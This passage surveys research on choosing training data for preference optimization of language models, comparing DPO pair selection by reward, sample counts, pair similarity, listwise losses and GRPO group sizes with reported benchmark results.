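The usual way to use a large sample is to train on its two extremes. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how far this approach scales. They used Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each in a base version that they first fine-tuned on chat data and in its developers' instruction-tuned version. Each model wrote 5 to 200 responses to every UltraFeedback prompt, ArmoRM scored them, and DPO trained on the highest-scoring response against the lowest. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Xiao and colleagues also tried two and 400 samples. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 23.8% before training and then changed as follows:

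| Samples per prompt | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 31.9% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 42.0% |

Going from two samples to five is the best value. It raised one model's win rate by 13 points and the other three models' by between 0.9 and 9.0 points, and with the token counts above it adds only 43% to the cost. Beyond five samples, the base Llama model's results fluctuated, the base Mistral model's tended to fall, and the instruction-tuned Mistral model's improved slightly before declining.

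To find out which end of the sample was causing the trouble, Xiao and colleagues picked seven of each prompt's 200 responses: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses form 21 pairs. They trained a separate model on each kind of pair, which made 84 models in all. The best results usually came from pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below it. They then repeated part of the test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples:

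| Rejected response | Chosen: highest | Chosen: mean + 2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| Mean − 2 SD | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| Mean − 1 SD | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Mean | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| Mean + 1 SD | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| Mean + 2 SD | 28.4% | |

In the first column, with the highest-scoring response as the winner, losers anywhere from the mean down to two standard deviations below it seem to give about the same result, although Xiao and colleagues emphasise the loser at two standard deviations below. The win rate drops only when the loser is nearly as good as the winner or is the worst response in the sample. Choosing a winner more than two standard deviations above the mean did not help either. The best of about 30 normally distributed samples already reaches two standard deviations above the mean on average.

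Xiao and colleagues argue that the lowest response does so much harm because its gap from the highest grows with the sample size, which saturates the term log σ(r_w − r_l) and weakens the learning signal. However, DPO uses the reward model's scores only to decide the winner, so every pair starts with the same loss. The training curves support a weaker version of the argument. Best-against-worst pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the highest win rate, which suggests that the policy found an easy way to tell the two responses apart. The worst of 400 responses may be garbled or cut short, and learning to avoid such text would teach the policy little about what separates a good answer from an ordinary one.

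Their remedy is to reject the worst of five random responses and choose the best of all n. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If rewards are normally distributed, the worst of five averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, but that is still on the plateau. With this rule, all four models improved as n rose from 5 to 200, apart from a small drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. With a different reward model, Skywork, the gains levelled off.

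The gains from more samples are small for the computation required. Choosing from 400 samples instead of five, with a rejected response that scored two standard deviations below the mean, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 45.2% to 49.1% and would take about 40 times as much computation with the token counts used here. The SimPO paper had already reported 48.2% for DPO on the same model with five samples, so the training set-up can matter about as much as hundreds of additional samples.

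### Should hard prompts get more samples?

Sampling more responses only for the hardest prompts takes less computation than doing so for every prompt, but Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025) found no benefit from it with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten responses, and for the hardest prompts they chose the best of 20 samples instead of the best of five. Two versions of this scheme scored 33.6% and 33.2% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 34.4% for five samples on every prompt. Taking the chosen responses from a 70-billion-parameter model did not help either.

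Dropping hard prompts worked better. Training on the easiest 30% raised the win rate to 38.9%, while a random 30% gave 33.5%. Part of this lead may come from tuning, because the researchers tested several cut-offs on AlpacaEval 2 itself. On Arena-Hard, the lead over the full set was only 1.3 points. Ranking the prompts also requires ten responses to each, so even with fewer prompts to train on, the whole procedure uses about 11,600 of the units above per original prompt, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary recipe with five samples.

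### How much does the rejected response matter?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They gave each prompt five responses of different quality, as judged by a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on different pairs. On UltraFeedback prompts, training on the best response paired with the worst raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 36.5%. Replacing the worst response in that pair with the second-best lowered the win rate by 2.9 points, while replacing the best with the second-worst lowered it by 10.7.

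Changing either response also changes the gap between the two, so they ran further tests to separate the effects. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap similar raised the win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the gap with identical chosen responses raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. This fits the plateau in Xiao and colleagues' results. The two studies disagree only about extremely bad responses, which a sample of five seldom contains.

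Pan and colleagues support their conclusion with a formula for the policy that minimises the DPO loss. If the chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions π_w and π_l, that policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

They infer from it that the chosen responses limit how good the policy can become. This is clear when β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, because the formula then reduces to π_w. At β = 0.1, however, the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities is raised to the tenth power. If one kind of answer is 1.5 times as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones, the optimal policy multiplies its reference probability by about 58, before normalisation. The policy can therefore favour the best kinds of answer much more strongly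 than the chosen data do. Coverage is still a limit, because DPO directly raises the probability of only those responses that appear in the data.

Imitation also explains much of the gain. When Pan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the best responses alone, its win rate was 35.8%, less than a point below DPO on the best and worst responses. The rejected responses made more difference on IFEval, where DPO scored 77.4% and imitation 74.1%, and on TruthfulQA, where DPO scored 62.2% and imitation 57.1%. The best responses in this experiment came from other models, so they could contain things the policy would rarely write. Imitating the best of a policy's own samples may achieve less.

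Even a little sampling from the policy can help. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of an existing dataset with on-policy data, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Replacing 20% gave 39.2%.

### Choosing a pair by more than its scores

The highest and lowest scores do not necessarily make the most useful pair. Two responses can differ in tone, layout and length as well as quality, and DPO trains on all these differences. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, therefore look for a large difference in reward between responses that are otherwise similar. For each pair in a list of N, they compute

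$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_w - r_l) - \tfrac12}{e + p + 1}$$

where e is the number of token edits that turn one response into the other and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference policy. They train on the pair with the highest value.

With five samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, this rule reduced the average reward gap by 15% and the average distance e + p by 24%. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.8%, compared with 22.8% for choosing the pair with the largest reward gap. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two rules tied at 22.4%. Ignoring the reward gap and choosing the most similar pair reduced that model's win rate to 14.8%, so similarity helps only when the two responses still have a real difference in quality.

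The number of pairs grows with the square of N, but comparing them takes little computation because the log-probabilities are a by-product of sampling and the reward model still scores each response once. Increasing N from 5 to 8 raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate from 22.41% to 23.35%. A gain this small in a single comparison could be chance, but it is consistent with the diminishing returns in the bell-curve calculation. Huang and Goyal suspect that samples from one model are too similar for much larger lists to help.

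### One good pair or the whole list?

Training on only the best and worst responses keeps a larger share of the training signal from a short list than from a long one. At the start of training, the all-pairs loss applies 75% of its total push to those two responses in a list of four, but only 44% in a list of eight. The rest goes to the middle responses, whose order the reward model is more likely to get wrong.

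In the controlled DRPO and PPA experiments, training on every pair from eight responses usually beat training on one pair from the same eight, but the experiments held only the data constant, not the computation. With the 27,400 units of computation needed to train on a whole list of eight, a developer could instead train on one pair from each of 2.1 times as many prompts, or choose one pair from 22 samples. The best of 22 is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.4 for the best of eight. None of these studies compares the alternatives using equal amounts of computation.

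Training on a well-chosen pair is probably enough for open-ended chat when prompts are plentiful, a noisy reward model supplies the labels, and all the samples come from one policy. Training on the whole list should help more when prompts are scarce, tests grade responses reliably, or the responses and scores already exist, as in UltraFeedback. Making the list longer doesn't always help much. LiPO-λ kept improving as its lists grew, but GraphDPO gained little beyond four responses. With noisy online rankings, four responses did not clearly improve on two without a robust loss.

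Another option is to sample and score eight responses, then train on four. This takes 17,800 units, about a third more than training on one pair. The four could be the best response, a poor but coherent one, and two in between with clearly different scores.

### GRPO already trains on lists

Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimization) sample a list for every prompt anyway. The current policy writes a group of G responses, a reward model or test scores them, and GRPO gives each response an advantage:

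$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Each update raises or lowers a response's log-probability in proportion to its advantage. The loss normally includes every response in the group, so GRPO already requires the compute to sample, score and train on a list.

The running example's labels, used as rewards, have a mean of 0.525 and a standard deviation of 0.286. The table compares the resulting advantages with the pushes from three listwise or pairwise losses when every score is 0.

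| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +1.31 | +0.26 | −0.09 | −1.49 |
| Softmax with graded targets | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| All pairs | +1.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| PL-DPO | +0.75 | +0.42 | −0.08 | −1.08 |

The GRPO and softmax rows are exactly proportional. The softmax loss pushes each response by its target share minus 1/K, which equals the difference between its label and the average label, divided by the sum of the labels. So for each prompt, the first update of a ListNet-style loss on fresh samples has the same direction as GRPO's, although the two methods weight prompts differently.

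The softmax loss and GRPO give different updates once the scores change. In the running example, B's score is too high, so the softmax loss lowers it. GRPO still raises it, because B's reward is above average and the advantage doesn't depend on the policy's current scores. GRPO corrects this by sampling again, since the group's average rises as good responses become more common, and a response like B may then fall below it. A listwise loss can use the same responses for several passes because its updates adjust to the scores, whereas GRPO needs a steady supply of new responses.

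*Follow the Winners* derives DPO and GRPO from a common framework. It treats training as statistical inference: given that a batch of responses received a certain ranking or had a certain winner, which policy should have produced it? With a Plackett–Luce likelihood and two responses, the answer is DPO. With a likelihood that only names a winner, each response's coefficient is

$$\alpha_i = r_i - \log \sum_j e^{r_j} \;\le\; r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_j r_j$$

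The right-hand side is GRPO's advantage before division by the standard deviation. In the example, the exact coefficients range from −1.05 for A to −1.85 for D, while GRPO's range from +0.38 to −0.43. The differences between candidates are the same, but GRPO's values are centred on zero. The connection with GRPO is looser than the one with DPO, because maximising an upper bound does not necessarily improve the quantity it bounds. GRPO also subtracts the same average from every reward, whereas a Plackett–Luce likelihood has a different baseline at each rank.

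### Are groups of two enough?

With two responses, GRPO becomes a pairwise method. If their rewards differ, the advantages are +1 and −1, whether the rewards are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.51 and 0.49. If the rewards tie, the pair contributes nothing. *Follow the Winners* credits Wu and colleagues' *It Takes Two* (2025) with showing that the gradients of GRPO and DPO correspond in the two-response case.

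Despite that correspondence, pairs may train a model less well than larger groups do, because a small group gives a noisy estimate of the policy's average reward. For a fixed total number of responses, using groups of size G multiplies the variance of the gradient by about 1 + 1/(G − 1), compared with knowing the average exactly. (The calculation leaves out the division by the standard deviation and assumes that the size of a response's gradient is unrelated to its reward.) The factor is 2 for pairs, 1.33 for groups of four, 1.14 for groups of eight and 1.07 for groups of sixteen. Groups of four or eight therefore get most of the reduction in variance, while pairs allow four times as many prompts as groups of eight.

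Group size also changes how much weight GRPO gives to rare successes. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time and samples 1,000 answers to it. Splitting the answers into pairs gives about 48 groups with both a right and a wrong answer, and each right answer in those groups gets an advantage of +1. Splitting them into groups of eight gives about 42 mixed groups, but a lone right answer gets +2.65. The larger groups put more weight on the successes without producing many more useful contrasts. A developer might partly imitate this effect by raising the learning rate on hard problems.

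### Training without groups

Groups are impractical when an attempt changes the system the model is working on. An agent investigating a security incident on a live server can't restart from the same state eight times. *Follow the Winners* replaces groups with a store of past attempts at many tasks. It draws C attempts at random, keeps the best K by reward, and trains the policy to imitate them. This adapts the cross-entropy method, an older optimization technique that repeatedly samples solutions and refits the sampler to the best ones.

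On Search-R1, a test of answering questions with a search tool, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 35.5% accuracy when trained on the best of every four attempts. Another research group reported 33.6% for the same model with GRPO and 32.5% with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. Small differences in set-up between the two groups could explain the lead. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, keeping one or two of every five attempts did about as well as GRPO with groups of eight.

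When the method kept the best three of every five attempts, training collapsed after the success rate peaked at around 40%. At that rate, 68% of random sets of five contain fewer than three successes, so the method fills the remaining places with failures and trains the policy to imitate them. If it keeps only the best attempt, it imitates a failure only when all five fail, which happens in 8% of sets. Comparing attempts at different tasks also ranks success on an easy task above a good attempt that narrowly fails a hard one. GRPO avoids this by comparing responses only with others to the same prompt.
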